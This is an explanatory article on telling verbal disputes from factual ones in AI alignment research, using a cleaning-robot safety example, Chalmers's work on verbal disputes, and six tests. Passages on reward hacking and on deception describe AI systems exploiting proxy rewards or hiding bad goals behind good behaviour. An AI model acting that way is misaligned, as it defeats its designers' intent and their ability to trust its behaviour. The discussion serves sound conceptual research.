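# Detecting When Alignment Disagreements Are Really About Different Formalisms

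## How the same safety claim can be true in one formalism and false in another

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, though researchers differ over which people and which intentions. Much of the work consists of arguing about safety claims, such as that a certain training method will produce an honest system, that a machine will let its operators switch it off, or that no test could ever guarantee good behaviour. To prove or refute such a claim, a researcher has to state it in a formalism, a set of explicit definitions and assumptions that makes the claim exact. Two researchers can put the same English sentence into different formalisms and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

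### Basic concepts

Most of the formalisms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some *state*, s. For a household robot, the state might include the robot's position, which doors are open and where the people are. The agent takes an *action*, a, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy*, π, is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. In current systems the policy is often a trained neural network. A *history*, h, is the whole sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on).

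The *reward*, r, is the number that a training process assigns to behaviour. Researchers usually add up the rewards along a history, often shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and call the average total that a policy earns its value, J(π). A *utility function*, u, instead ranks outcomes numerically to represent an agent's preferences. Its scale is arbitrary. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains, multiplying every utility by three and adding five leaves the represented preferences unchanged. *Expected utility*, E[u], is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a policy leaves the house clean (utility 10) nine times in ten and otherwise breaks a vase (utility −20), its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

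Usage varies even at this level. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses π for the agent itself. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) attach "reward" to a complete outcome, which makes it look much more like a utility function than a score for a single step. Reinforcement learning also has no standard model of an agent, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, although it has a standard mathematical model of an environment (the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next).

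### One robot, two verdicts

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot and wants it to keep out of the nursery. The company tests the trained robot in 1,000 houses, and it enters the nursery in 3 of them. Ruth, a researcher, calls a robot safe if it enters the nursery in fewer than 1% of houses, so she concludes that this robot is safe. Her colleague Omar concludes that it is not, because he calls a robot safe only if there is no possible house in which it would enter the nursery.

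Ruth and Omar agree on the facts. The observed rate is 0.3%, and a 95% confidence interval puts the true rate below 0.9%, so Ruth's conclusion is well supported if the test houses resemble the houses where the robot will work. Omar's conclusion follows from any one of the three entries. If either used the other's definition, they would reach the other's conclusion. But they need different evidence. If the robot had stayed out of all 1,000 nurseries, Ruth would have been even more confident, but Omar would have had no proof, because the robot might still enter a nursery in a house that wasn't tested.

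The example is artificial, but the same situation arises in real research. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to formalize the requirement that a policy be safe. One of them, close to Ruth's, caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. Another, closer to Omar's, requires the agent to respect a limit at every step with probability 1. Two more cap an expected total, such as the average number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states.

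That last kind of definition can contradict Ruth's even when both use 1%. Suppose the robot lingers for five time steps in each of the three nurseries. That makes 15 unsafe steps over 1,000 houses, or 0.015 per house, which exceeds a limit of 0.01. The proportion of houses with any entry is still 0.003, well within the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with suitably chosen costs and no discounting, satisfying the limit on the total guarantees satisfying the limit on the probability, but the converse fails.

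### Five choices in a formal definition

Ruth and Omar differ only over whether to speak of all houses or the typical house. A formal definition of a safety property involves at least five such choices, any of which can change whether a safety claim is true: what the definition's functions range over; whether it describes the training process or the trained model; whether it covers behaviour or internal structure; what it assumes about people and the environment; and whether it applies to all systems, at least one system or the typical one.

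A reward function may score single states or whole histories, and the difference limits what it can express. Suppose an owner wants a robot to clean exactly one of two spare bedrooms and doesn't care which. If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in now, and the rewards add up, it can't express this request, because for either bedroom to beat none, each must add to the total, and then both together beat one. A function on histories can easily express it. Abel and Ho restate a similar but general theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward on the latest state can capture.

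The set of policies under consideration matters just as much. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can safely use a proxy reward in place of the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ on the true reward but lower on the proxy. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy is the same except that it gives nothing for the kitchen. If a policy is any set of rooms to clean, there are eight policies, and the two rewards never rank two of them in opposite orders, so the proxy is unhackable.

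Now suppose the robot can choose at random. Let π clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability one half, and let π′ clean only the bedroom. The true reward prefers π, by 1.5 to 1, but the proxy prefers π′, by 1 to 0.5. The pair of reward functions is now hackable, though only the set of policies has changed. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set contains all randomised policies, the only unhackable proxies are useless ones, which either rank every policy equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. They also prove that if the set is finite, there is an unhackable proxy that does neither. So the claim "a useful unhackable proxy exists" is false in the first formalism and true in the second.

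A definition of safety must also specify whether it covers the training process or the trained model, because "the robot is safe" can be true of either one and false of the other. Some of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey come from work that demands safety during training, because mistakes during learning are unacceptable for a robot exploring another planet or a system choosing medical treatments. A cleaning robot could meet that demand by never entering a nursery during training, then enter one after delivery in a house with an unfamiliar layout. It could also enter dozens of nurseries during training and never enter one again.

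Behavioural and mechanistic definitions of the same property can disagree in ways that are hard to see from outside. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it. The program is deceptive in those cases under a behavioural definition but never under a mechanistic one, because nothing in it selects the false report for its effect on the listener. Conversely, a system with bad internal goals might behave well when that is useful to it, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They also note that an agent that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. They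 therefore test how a language model moves through a grid and also read its internal activations, from which they recover a rough map of the grid.

Looking inside a system doesn't remove the need to choose a definition, though. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that both approaches measure only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. One example is a mouse in a maze with a black hole where the cheese should be. Every route ends in the hole, so a mouse that wants the hole and a mouse that wanders at random behave identically. Whether such a mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

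Safety claims often depend on unstated assumptions about people and the environment. Ruth's 1% is a rate over some population of houses. If the test houses had closed nursery doors and the customers leave theirs open, her figure is weak evidence about the customers' houses. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that developers should state such conditions explicitly, as makers of automated vehicles do, and that without them nobody can meaningfully assess the risk of a general-purpose model.

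In theoretical work, a result may depend entirely on its conditions. Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective about outcomes will bring about catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and chooses whichever policy scores best on its objective. "Catastrophic" also has a technical meaning: performance below a threshold that lies between what an agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary objective and what a policy achieves with no information. The upper end of that range is roughly the status quo, so the definition can be read to count any outcome worse than the status quo as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues have far worse outcomes in mind, but a critic who denies that "catastrophe" follows may be using the word in its ordinary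 sense.

Finally, whether a safety claim is true can depend on whether it is about all cases, some cases or typical cases. Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no real training run would ever move from one policy to the other. They accept that this is conservative because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting notion of an unhackable proxy too restrictive and proposes another definition of reward hacking. A researcher who says that a proxy "can be hacked" and one who says that it "doesn't get hacked" may therefore both be right, one about the worst case and the other about the usual one.

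### Why the differences go unstated

Ruth and Omar would not have contradicted each other if they had written down their definitions first. People often don't, partly because they use words that already have meanings in other fields. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports that there is no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and traces the idea through cybernetics, artificial life, software engineering, reinforcement learning and philosophy. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists older definitions that required an agent to be benevolent, or never to knowingly state a falsehood, which would rule out an agent that lies. A language model that keeps no memory between interactions is not an agent under the working definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), but it can be one in reinforcement learning, where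 the term can cover anything that selects actions in response to its inputs.

Khlaaf objects that AI researchers took the word "safety" from safety engineering and then used it for systems that do what their makers intend. In safety engineering, a system can meet its specification perfectly and still be unsafe, because the specification itself may cause harm. In her example of an automated car, getting into the correct lane before a turn is a system requirement, while doing so without forcing other drivers to brake hard is a safety requirement. A safety engineer and an AI researcher could agree that the car does exactly what its designers wanted and still disagree about whether that makes it safe.

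Authors also leave parts of a definition to context, usually because repeating every condition in every sentence would make a paper unreadable. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is relative to an environment and that they will often leave the environment out. But these qualifications get lost when other papers restate the results. *Correlated Proxies*, reviewing earlier definitions, says that a proxy is unhackable only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. That describes the theorem about the set of all randomised policies, but if the policy set isn't mentioned, it contradicts the theorem about finite policy sets. Sometimes even the people who rely on an assumption don't notice it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the finite-set theorem also needs a condition that excludes a degenerate case, and that the original proof had used this condition without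 stating it. The same paper explains in a footnote that it uses "model" to mean a model of the environment, whereas other authors in the field sometimes use it to mean the policy.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024) argues in *Dreams of AI alignment* that technical terms also bring in connotations that the mathematics does not contain. "Reward" suggests something the system likes or wants, but in training it is a number that determines how the system gets adjusted. "Agent" suggests a will of its own, and researchers often use the term merely because they used a technique from reinforcement learning. "Objective" can mean the quantity that a training process minimises or something inside the trained system that steers its choices, and a reader who confuses the two has adopted a substantial hypothesis without noticing. Turner borrows a remedy from an old memo by the computer scientist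 Drew McDermott, who advised programmers to call a program's main loop G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND and see whether anyone still believes that it understands.

Several readers objected in the comments. One wrote that by "expectation" he means a weighted average, not anything about an inner consciousness. He argued that critics should target faulty arguments instead of vocabulary, because if a loaded word has led someone to a wrong conclusion, unpacking the word will expose the bad step. Turner replied that he had concluded people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that mirrored their words, and that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours to such confusions himself. This is one researcher's testimony and doesn't show how common the problem is. Turner conceded in the same exchange that the essay doesn't support his larger claim that much of the case for AI accident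 risk comes down to word games. Another commenter took a prominent argument for that risk, replaced "reward" with a neutral description of whatever got reinforced in training, and maintained that the argument held up just as well.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) find the same double meanings in "agent", "alignment" and "reasoning". They worry mainly about the public, who hear the rich everyday sense while experts can fall back on the narrow one. They quote a view that such terms are harmless when specialists talk among themselves. Turner's lost hours count against that view, since he and most of the people he was talking to were specialists.

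## What makes a dispute verbal

Philosophers often introduce verbal disputes with a story from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks around the tree. The squirrel moves around the trunk just as fast, so the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south, west and back to the north, then the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. James thought that once people make this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

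Ruth and Omar's argument about the cleaning robot looks very similar, but what the two cases have in common is surprisingly hard to define. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, starts from the idea that the parties to a verbal dispute agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language that describes them. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people as well as the sentence. A dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" may be verbal if both people agree about how the man and the animal moved, but it is factual if they disagree because one of them thinks the animal was a mouse.

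### Four candidate definitions

On the simplest proposal, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the sentence is equivalent by definition to one claim for one party and to a different claim for the other, and the parties agree about whether each claim is true. The equivalences must hold by definition, because if any believed equivalence were enough, every dispute would be verbal. For example, suppose two mathematicians disagree about a conjecture. The one who believes it thinks it has the same truth value as 1 = 1, and the one who rejects it thinks it has the same truth value as 1 = 2. They agree that 1 = 1 is true and 1 = 2 is false, so their dispute would count as verbal.

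Chalmers thinks this proposal correctly identifies some verbal disputes but misses others, because many words have no clear definition. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael disagrees with the biologist Linnaeus and insists that a whale is a fish. Both could agree that whales superficially resemble fish but have lungs and warm blood like mammals. They would then disagree only about which kind of resemblance should determine what we call a "fish", although neither may be able to define the word.

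Another proposal is that a dispute is verbal when the disputed sentence expresses different propositions for the two parties, one party asserts the first and the other denies the second, and they agree about the truth of both. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) repeats a counterexample from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Balcerak Jackson 2014). Fozzy says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a native German speaker, denies it because he assumes that "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, which is a million million. Guido intends to speak ordinary English, so his sentence contradicts Fozzy's and is false, but they don't disagree about how many people there are. Chalmers describes squirrel-watchers in the same position, who use "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community. He calls disputes that fit the two-propositions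 definition "narrowly verbal" and looks for a broader definition that includes cases like these.

The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed a thought experiment that covers Guido's case. Everyone in one community talks as Fozzy does, and everyone in another talks as Guido does. The dispute is verbal if Fozzy and Guido, interpreting both languages correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in his own community's language. In Guido's community, "billion" would mean a million million, so they would agree.

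In Chalmers's counterexample to Hirsch, Sue says something false that she believes. Anna says that Sue didn't lie. Ben says that she did, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, but he would change his mind if he reflected on his own concept of lying. That concept is already the same as Anna's, and Ben doesn't rely on his community for the meaning of "lie", so moving him to a community of people just like him wouldn't change what he means by the word. Hirsch's test therefore appears to classify the dispute as factual, even though Anna and Ben agree about everything Sue said and believed.

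Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. "In virtue of" means that the disagreement about meaning explains the dispute in the right way. If two people quarrel about a word, come to hate each other and then contradict each other about everything, their later disputes aren't verbal. As a rough check, Chalmers suggests asking whether reasonable parties would agree about the sentence if they agreed on what the word meant.

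Cohnitz objects that this definition requires speakers to have beliefs about what words mean. Young children use words competently before they seem able to think about words as words. Guido's mistaken belief is also hard to state, since he would agree that "billion" means billion. Cohnitz prefers to compare the cases to which each speaker is disposed to apply the word. Chalmers gives a partial answer: the beliefs may be tacit, and his rough check doesn't require any such beliefs. But he also says he is pointing to a familiar phenomenon, not drawing its exact boundary.

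### Wholly verbal, partly verbal and merely verbal

Disputes can be verbal to different degrees. In *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, Kocurek classifies them exactly, by whether each party accepts or rejects the disputed sentence in the other's sense. Ruth accepts "the robot is safe" and Omar rejects it. Their dispute is wholly verbal if Ruth doesn't accept the sentence in Omar's sense and Omar doesn't reject it in Ruth's. Both conditions hold, since Ruth knows about the three nurseries and Omar accepts that the rate is below 1%.

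Now suppose Omar suspects that the test houses were unusually easy and that the true rate is 2%. He rejects the sentence in both senses, while Ruth still accepts it in her sense and rejects it in his. The dispute is now partly verbal, because it would end if they both adopted Omar's definition, but they would still disagree about the rate if they both adopted Ruth's.

People can also use different definitions without having a verbal dispute. Suppose Omar relaxes his standard and calls a robot safe if it enters the nursery in fewer than 0.5% of houses, while Ruth's limit is still 1%. Ruth thinks the rate is 0.3% and Omar thinks it is 2%, so by either standard she would call the robot safe and he would call it unsafe. Kocurek would classify this dispute as wholly factual, because the difference between the standards plays no part in it. Chalmers would count it as partly verbal, because the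 parties take the sentence to mean different things and disagree about whether it is true in at least one of those senses. Kocurek and Chalmers differ here only in how they use the term "verbal dispute".

The term "merely verbal" is less settled. Chalmers uses it for verbal disputes in which nothing important depends on the word, and Kocurek uses it for disputes that come from a misunderstanding, as when one person means a riverbank by "bank" and the other means a place that holds money. Some wholly verbal disputes are important and involve no misunderstanding. For example, New York taxes sandwiches, and its tax bulletin lists burritos as sandwiches. Two legislators who know what a burrito is and how each of them uses "sandwich" might still argue about whether a burrito is one, because the tax depends on the answer. If they are really arguing about how people should use the word, philosophers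 call their argument a metalinguistic negotiation.

The opposite of a verbal dispute is *verbal agreement*, in which people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Ruth and Omar might both sign a statement that the company should sell only safe robots, but Ruth would expect it to sell the cleaning robot and Omar would expect it not to. Verbal agreement is probably harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who think they agree have no reason to ask each other what they mean.

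### Objections

Chalmers argues that there could be verbal disputes even if no sentence were true by meaning alone. He is replying to a worry raised by W. V. Quine's argument that there is no principled line between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "vixens are female foxes", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. If Quine was right, it may seem that no dispute can be purely about meaning. Chalmers replies that Quine's doubts concern sentences, whereas "verbal" describes a dispute between particular people. The same sentence could cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. In a later version of *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers adds that philosophers who reject the distinction Quine attacked often talk about verbal disputes anyway.

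Someone might also insist that the squirrel dispute is a real one, about what going round *is*. Chalmers asks what would depend on the answer once everyone knows how the man and the squirrel moved. If his opponents still object to calling such disputes verbal, he offers to call them "schmerbal" instead, because the choice of that word doesn't matter either.

Disputes over logical words are harder to classify. Classical logicians accept every sentence of the form "A or not A", while intuitionists accept one only when they can prove or refute A. This dispute arguably comes from a disagreement about what "not" means, so it seems to satisfy Chalmers's definition, but many logicians think it is substantive. Chalmers suggests that it is verbal if both sides accept that "not" could have either meaning and disagree only about which one people use. It is less clearly verbal if one side denies that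 the other's meaning is possible.

*Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants* (Restall, 2015) shows why distinguishing two senses of "not" doesn't help much in the dispute between intuitionists and classical logicians. Suppose a language contains two words, not₁ and not₂, and both obey a minimal rule that the two sides accept: premises entail "not A" exactly when adding A to them produces a contradiction. "Not₁ A" and A contradict each other, so by the rule for not₂, "not₁ A" entails "not₂ A". The same argument works in the other direction, so the two words are equivalent. The logicians can still disagree about which inferences are valid, but they can't settle that by saying one of them meant not₁ and the other not₂.

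Restall also describes a way to make any dispute disappear, which he calls "the way of the undergraduate relativist": treating every word in one person's vocabulary as unrelated to every word in the other's. If each position is consistent by itself, the two can then never contradict each other. But nothing either person says has any bearing on what the other says, and they can't even join a sentence from each vocabulary with "and". So to establish that a dispute is verbal, it isn't enough to show that the contradiction vanishes when the parties' words are kept apart. The parties also need some shared language in which to compare what they meant.

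Jenkins (2014), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, defines a merely verbal dispute as one in which the parties sincerely engage in what looks like a dispute but don't disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to because they use some piece of language differently. The definition doesn't mention beliefs about meaning, and the word "sincerely" excludes actors and people playing devil's advocate. According to Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, Jenkins also rejects the view that a dispute is merely verbal if and only if neutral terminology would resolve it, because the parties to a merely verbal dispute may lack the neutral words they need or be too irrational to stop arguing.

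Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, complains that Jenkins doesn't explain how to identify a dispute's subject matter. In Miller's example, Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says that it was 69.8%. Both are right, because Aidan means the Alaska primary and Evan means the one in Hawaii. Miller's solution is to look at the *common ground*, the set of propositions that the speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation. Both figures belong to it, but neither speaker realises which one the other is stating. Research papers can cause the same confusion when they leave readers to infer the environment or the set of policies from context, as the papers on reward hacking do.

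Cohnitz raises the most radical objection, that people can talk past each other even when no change of terminology would help. In an example he takes from Chalmers, humans and Martians look at two apples on a bare table. Humans count two objects, but Martians count three, because they regard any collection of objects as another object. They could agree that there are two "human-objects" and three "Martian-objects". But suppose that each species has its own basic concept of existence, which it can't analyse further or explain to the other. The humans might still insist that the third object doesn't really exist, and the Martians that it does. Cohnitz calls this a *deep conceptual disagreement*. The parties wouldn't disagree if they shared a concept, but no distinction available to both would end the argument.

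Chalmers would treat the leftover argument as substantive if "exist" is what he calls a bedrock term, one so basic that nobody can restate disputes about it in simpler words. His other candidates include "ought" and "conscious". Cohnitz thinks this counts philosophical disputes as substantive too easily, since they usually involve very basic words. But he concedes that showing a real dispute to be a deep conceptual disagreement would take further evidence, and he doesn't say what evidence.

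### When the words have formal definitions

The definitional proposal fails for Ishmael's whale because "fish" had no agreed definition. In technical work, though, the parties can often write down their definitions. They can then replace the contested word with each definition in turn and check whether they agree about the two resulting claims. Ruth and Omar agree about both, so we don't need a theory of meaning to conclude that their dispute is verbal.

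Finding out whether the parties agree can take serious work. Suppose two researchers define "safe" differently, and one concludes that a system is safe while the other concludes that it isn't. If a third researcher then proves that the definitions are equivalent, at least one of the first two made a mistake about the system, so their dispute wasn't verbal.

A written definition also helps only if people have adopted it. Chalmers imagines introducing the word "glub" for purple books. Anyone who denies that glubs are purple books is arguably disagreeing with him only about the word, but he warns that people soon stop using even stipulated words strictly as defined. Many people who use a technical term have never chosen a definition. Kocurek distinguishes speakers who haven't decided what they mean from speakers who defer to someone else. A manager might call the robot safe without having decided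 whether rolling one wheel over the nursery threshold counts as entering. More information about the robot won't reveal what she meant, because she still has to choose. Kocurek considers every meaning that a speaker leaves open, and calls the dispute wholly verbal only if the parties have no factual disagreement under any of them.

Deference is easier to deal with in practice. Suppose two engineers both intend to use "unhackable" as Skalse and colleagues defined it, but one has forgotten that the definition is relative to a set of policies. Their dispute is verbal on one of Kocurek's two accounts, because they interpret the word differently, but factual on the other, because they have the same plan for using it. On either account, they can settle the dispute by reading the paper.

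### Two notations with one content

The disputes about the robot all involved one word with two meanings, but people can also be misled by two notations with the same meaning. Miller gives the example of two people who don't realise that "soccer" and "football", as they each use the words, name the same sport. Pointing out two meanings would be the wrong remedy here, because there is only one.

Two different utility functions can describe the same preferences. The earlier policy that cleans the house nine times in ten (utility 10) and otherwise breaks a vase (−20) had an expected utility of 7. A more cautious policy always leaves the house half clean, with utility 5, so the risky policy is better. If we replace u with 2u + 3, the three outcomes have utilities of 23, −37 and 13, and the risky policy is still better, by 17 to 13. Whichever policy has the higher expected utility on one scale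 also has it on the other, because E[2u + 3] = 2E[u] + 3. Two researchers who argued over whether a broken vase is worth −20 or −37 would be disagreeing only about which scale to use, if they meant only to describe the same agent's preferences.

Other changes of scale do alter the content. Cubing the utilities keeps the three outcomes in the same order, at 1,000, −8,000 and 125. But the risky policy now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 8,000 = 100, which is less than the cautious policy's 125, so the cautious policy is better. Someone who cares only about how an agent ranks certain outcomes can treat u and u³ as two notations for the same thing, but someone who also cares about risk can't. Even 2u + 3 can change which policy is best. If a robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it finishes cleaning, its best policy is to finish quickly. If the designer doubles each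 reward and adds 3, the robot receives +1 per step, and its best policy is never to finish.

Philosophers of science ask the same question about whole theories. Two theories are *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions about everything observable. They are *theoretically equivalent* if they also give the same description of the world and differ only in how they are written. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the centre of the solar system is at absolute rest or moving at a constant velocity, but if absolute rest exists, the two versions make different claims about the world.

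By a common formal criterion, two theories are equivalent if each can be translated into the other without changing what follows from what, and if translating a sentence there and back yields something equivalent to the original. Restall uses the example of two logics, one with "and", "or" and "not", and the other with only "or" and "not". The second can express "A and B" as "not (not A or not B)", so it can express everything the first can.

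Chalmers warns that a translation both sides accept doesn't prove they mean the same thing. Some philosophers think only present things exist, and others think past and future things exist too. The first group can translate the second's "exists" as "existed, exists or will exist", and the second can translate the first's as "exists and is present". Each side would then accept everything the other says. But if both were using "exists" in the same basic sense, the translations have changed what each side was saying, and the two sides still disagree.

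## Tests that show whether a dispute is verbal

Ruth and Omar could end their argument about the cleaning robot in a few minutes because each can say exactly what they mean by "safe". People who argue about a vaguer word, or one with a long technical definition, need a more systematic way to find out whether they disagree about anything besides its meaning. They can work through six tests in order. No single test is enough, because some check for a difference in meaning and others check for a disagreement about the world.

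Suppose first that Ruth and Omar disagree only about the word. Both accept the results from the 1,000 test houses and think those houses resemble the ones where customers will use the robot.

### Test 1: write out both definitions

Each party writes a definition of the contested word, making all five choices that a formal definition of safety involves. The parties then list where their definitions differ.

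| Choice | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| What the definition scores | A whole visit to a house | A whole visit to a house |
| Training process or trained system | The trained robot | The trained robot |
| Behaviour or internal structure | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| Assumed environment | Customers' houses | Any possible house |
| All, some or typical cases | Nursery entered in fewer than 1% of houses | Nursery entered in none |

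Ruth and Omar agree on the first three lines. Ruth had only mentioned a percentage, so to fill in the fourth she has to decide which houses it is a percentage of.

*Alignment Games* (2026), which is about people working together on a task, offers a looser list for people whose ideas are too informal for such a table. Collaborators may consider different things, as when one programmer cares whether code is readable and another never thinks about it. They may also weigh the same considerations differently or want different outcomes. The list also picks up disputes that aren't verbal, because people who want different outcomes can mean the same thing by every word.

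The main weakness of this test is that people can be wrong about their own definitions. In an example from Cohnitz, one person thinks "bachelor" means any man, and another thinks it means any unmarried person. If they discussed particular people, they might discover that both apply the word only to unmarried men, and so mean the same thing by it. Similarly, if Omar calls his vacuum cleaner safe even though it would start a fire in some possible house, he isn't using the definition he wrote down.

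### Test 2: split the word in two

Chalmers recommends the *subscript gambit* for disputes about what something is. The parties stop using the contested word and introduce a new word for each definition. Let "safe₁" mean that the robot enters the nursery in fewer than 1% of customers' houses, and let "safe₂" mean that it would not enter the nursery in any possible house. Ruth and Omar agree that the robot is safe₁ but not safe₂, so they no longer contradict each other.

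Other disputes remain after the term is split in two. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Once they call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, they may still disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible. That disagreement would be real, and clearer than the original one.

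If someone objected that the split avoids the real question of whether safety is safe₁ or safe₂, Chalmers would ask what depends on the answer, as he does about the squirrel. A more practical problem is that the new words keep the associations of the old one. A manager who hears that the robot is "safe-one" may remember only that it is safe.

### Test 3: ban the word

The subscript gambit is a special case of Chalmers's *method of elimination*, which doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute, so that settling it would at least partly settle the original. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

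For example, two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. Ruth and Omar have no disagreement left once they give up "safe", "dangerous" and "harmless". They agree that the robot entered three nurseries in 1,000 houses, that it will enter fewer than 1% of customers' nurseries, and that it would enter the nursery in some possible house.

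If the new sentence contains another word the parties may understand differently, they ban that word too and repeat the test. For instance, people arguing about free will might find that they disagree about moral responsibility, and then have to check whether they mean the same thing by "responsibility".

Chalmers warns that the method isn't mechanical, because the parties still have to judge whether the remaining disagreement is verbal. That is the same kind of question they began with, so the method helps only if the new case is clearer than the old one. The parties may also uncover a factual disagreement that accompanies a wholly verbal dispute, if they disagree about what some fact is evidence for. Chalmers expects this to be uncommon and not very harmful, since they would then be discussing a real question.

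### Test 4: look for a separating case

A *separating case* is a system or situation that fits one definition but not the other. The parties agree on a description of it that leaves out the contested word, and then each says whether the word applies. If their answers differ, they probably mean different things by the word, although one of them may have misapplied it. The cleaning robot is a separating case because it meets Ruth's definition but not Omar's.

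Cohnitz discusses an example from the philosopher Jeffrey Goodman, in which Greta and Hanna have different theories of free will. Greta thinks the case of a kleptomaniac refutes Hanna's theory, while Hanna thinks it confirms her theory. Goodman believed they could still be communicating successfully. Cohnitz doubts they could make progress unless they understood "free" similarly enough to agree about such cases.

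A separating case shows that two definitions differ, but not that the difference explains the dispute. For instance, Ruth's limit was 1% and Omar's was 0.5%, so a robot with a rate of 0.7% would have separated them, but they were arguing about their own robot's rate. Failing to find a separating case doesn't prove that the definitions agree, because there may be one nobody has thought of. When both definitions are formal, someone may be able to prove that no such case exists.

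### Test 5: compare predictions

Each party says what they expect to observe, and they check whether their predictions differ. If the company tested the robot in another 1,000 houses of the same kind, Ruth and Omar would both expect about three entries. The predictions have to avoid the contested word. If Omar predicted that inspectors would find the robot unsafe, he and Ruth would then have to work out how the inspectors define "unsafe".

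This test can miss real disagreements. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether a conjecture is true of all numbers may expect the same result from every calculation anyone will ever run. The same can happen with a claim about all possible AI systems. In these cases, a more useful test is to ask what each party would accept as a proof or a counterexample.

### Test 6: ask which decision would change

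Finally, the parties ask what anyone would do differently if one of them were right. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think the company should sell any robot that enters fewer than 1% of customers' nurseries. Omar wouldn't call such a robot safe, but he thinks perfection is too much to ask of a household product. Both would therefore sell this one. If they agreed about all the facts but Omar wanted to keep the robot off the market, they would really disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and comparing predictions wouldn't reveal it.

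A decision can also depend on a purely verbal question, as the tax on burritos does. Similarly, whether someone had fulfilled a contract to deliver a "safe" robot would depend on what "safe" means. Some factual disputes, however, affect no decision. Chalmers's example is whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi include an odd or an even number of odd digits.

Ruth and Omar have now found that they differ only in their definitions, so their dispute is wholly verbal. They can end it by reporting that the robot enters about 0.3% of nurseries and that nobody can rule out an entry in any particular house, without calling the robot safe or unsafe.

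### The same robot with a real disagreement

We now return to the version in which Omar thinks the test houses were unusually easy and the true rate is 2%. He suspects that most of them had closed nursery doors, whereas customers usually leave theirs open. Ruth thinks the test houses were typical.

Writing out the definitions gives the same table as before, and a robot with a rate of 0.3% in customers' houses would still separate the two definitions. The subscript gambit gives a different result. Ruth and Omar agree that the robot isn't safe₂, but Ruth says it is safe₁ and Omar says it isn't.

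If they ban "safe", they might first say they disagree about whether the test houses resembled customers' houses. But "resembled" may cause the same problem, because any two groups of houses are alike in some ways and different in others. If they ban that word too, they might find they disagree about whether nursery doors are open more often in customers' houses than in the test houses. The company can check this by observing how often the doors are open.

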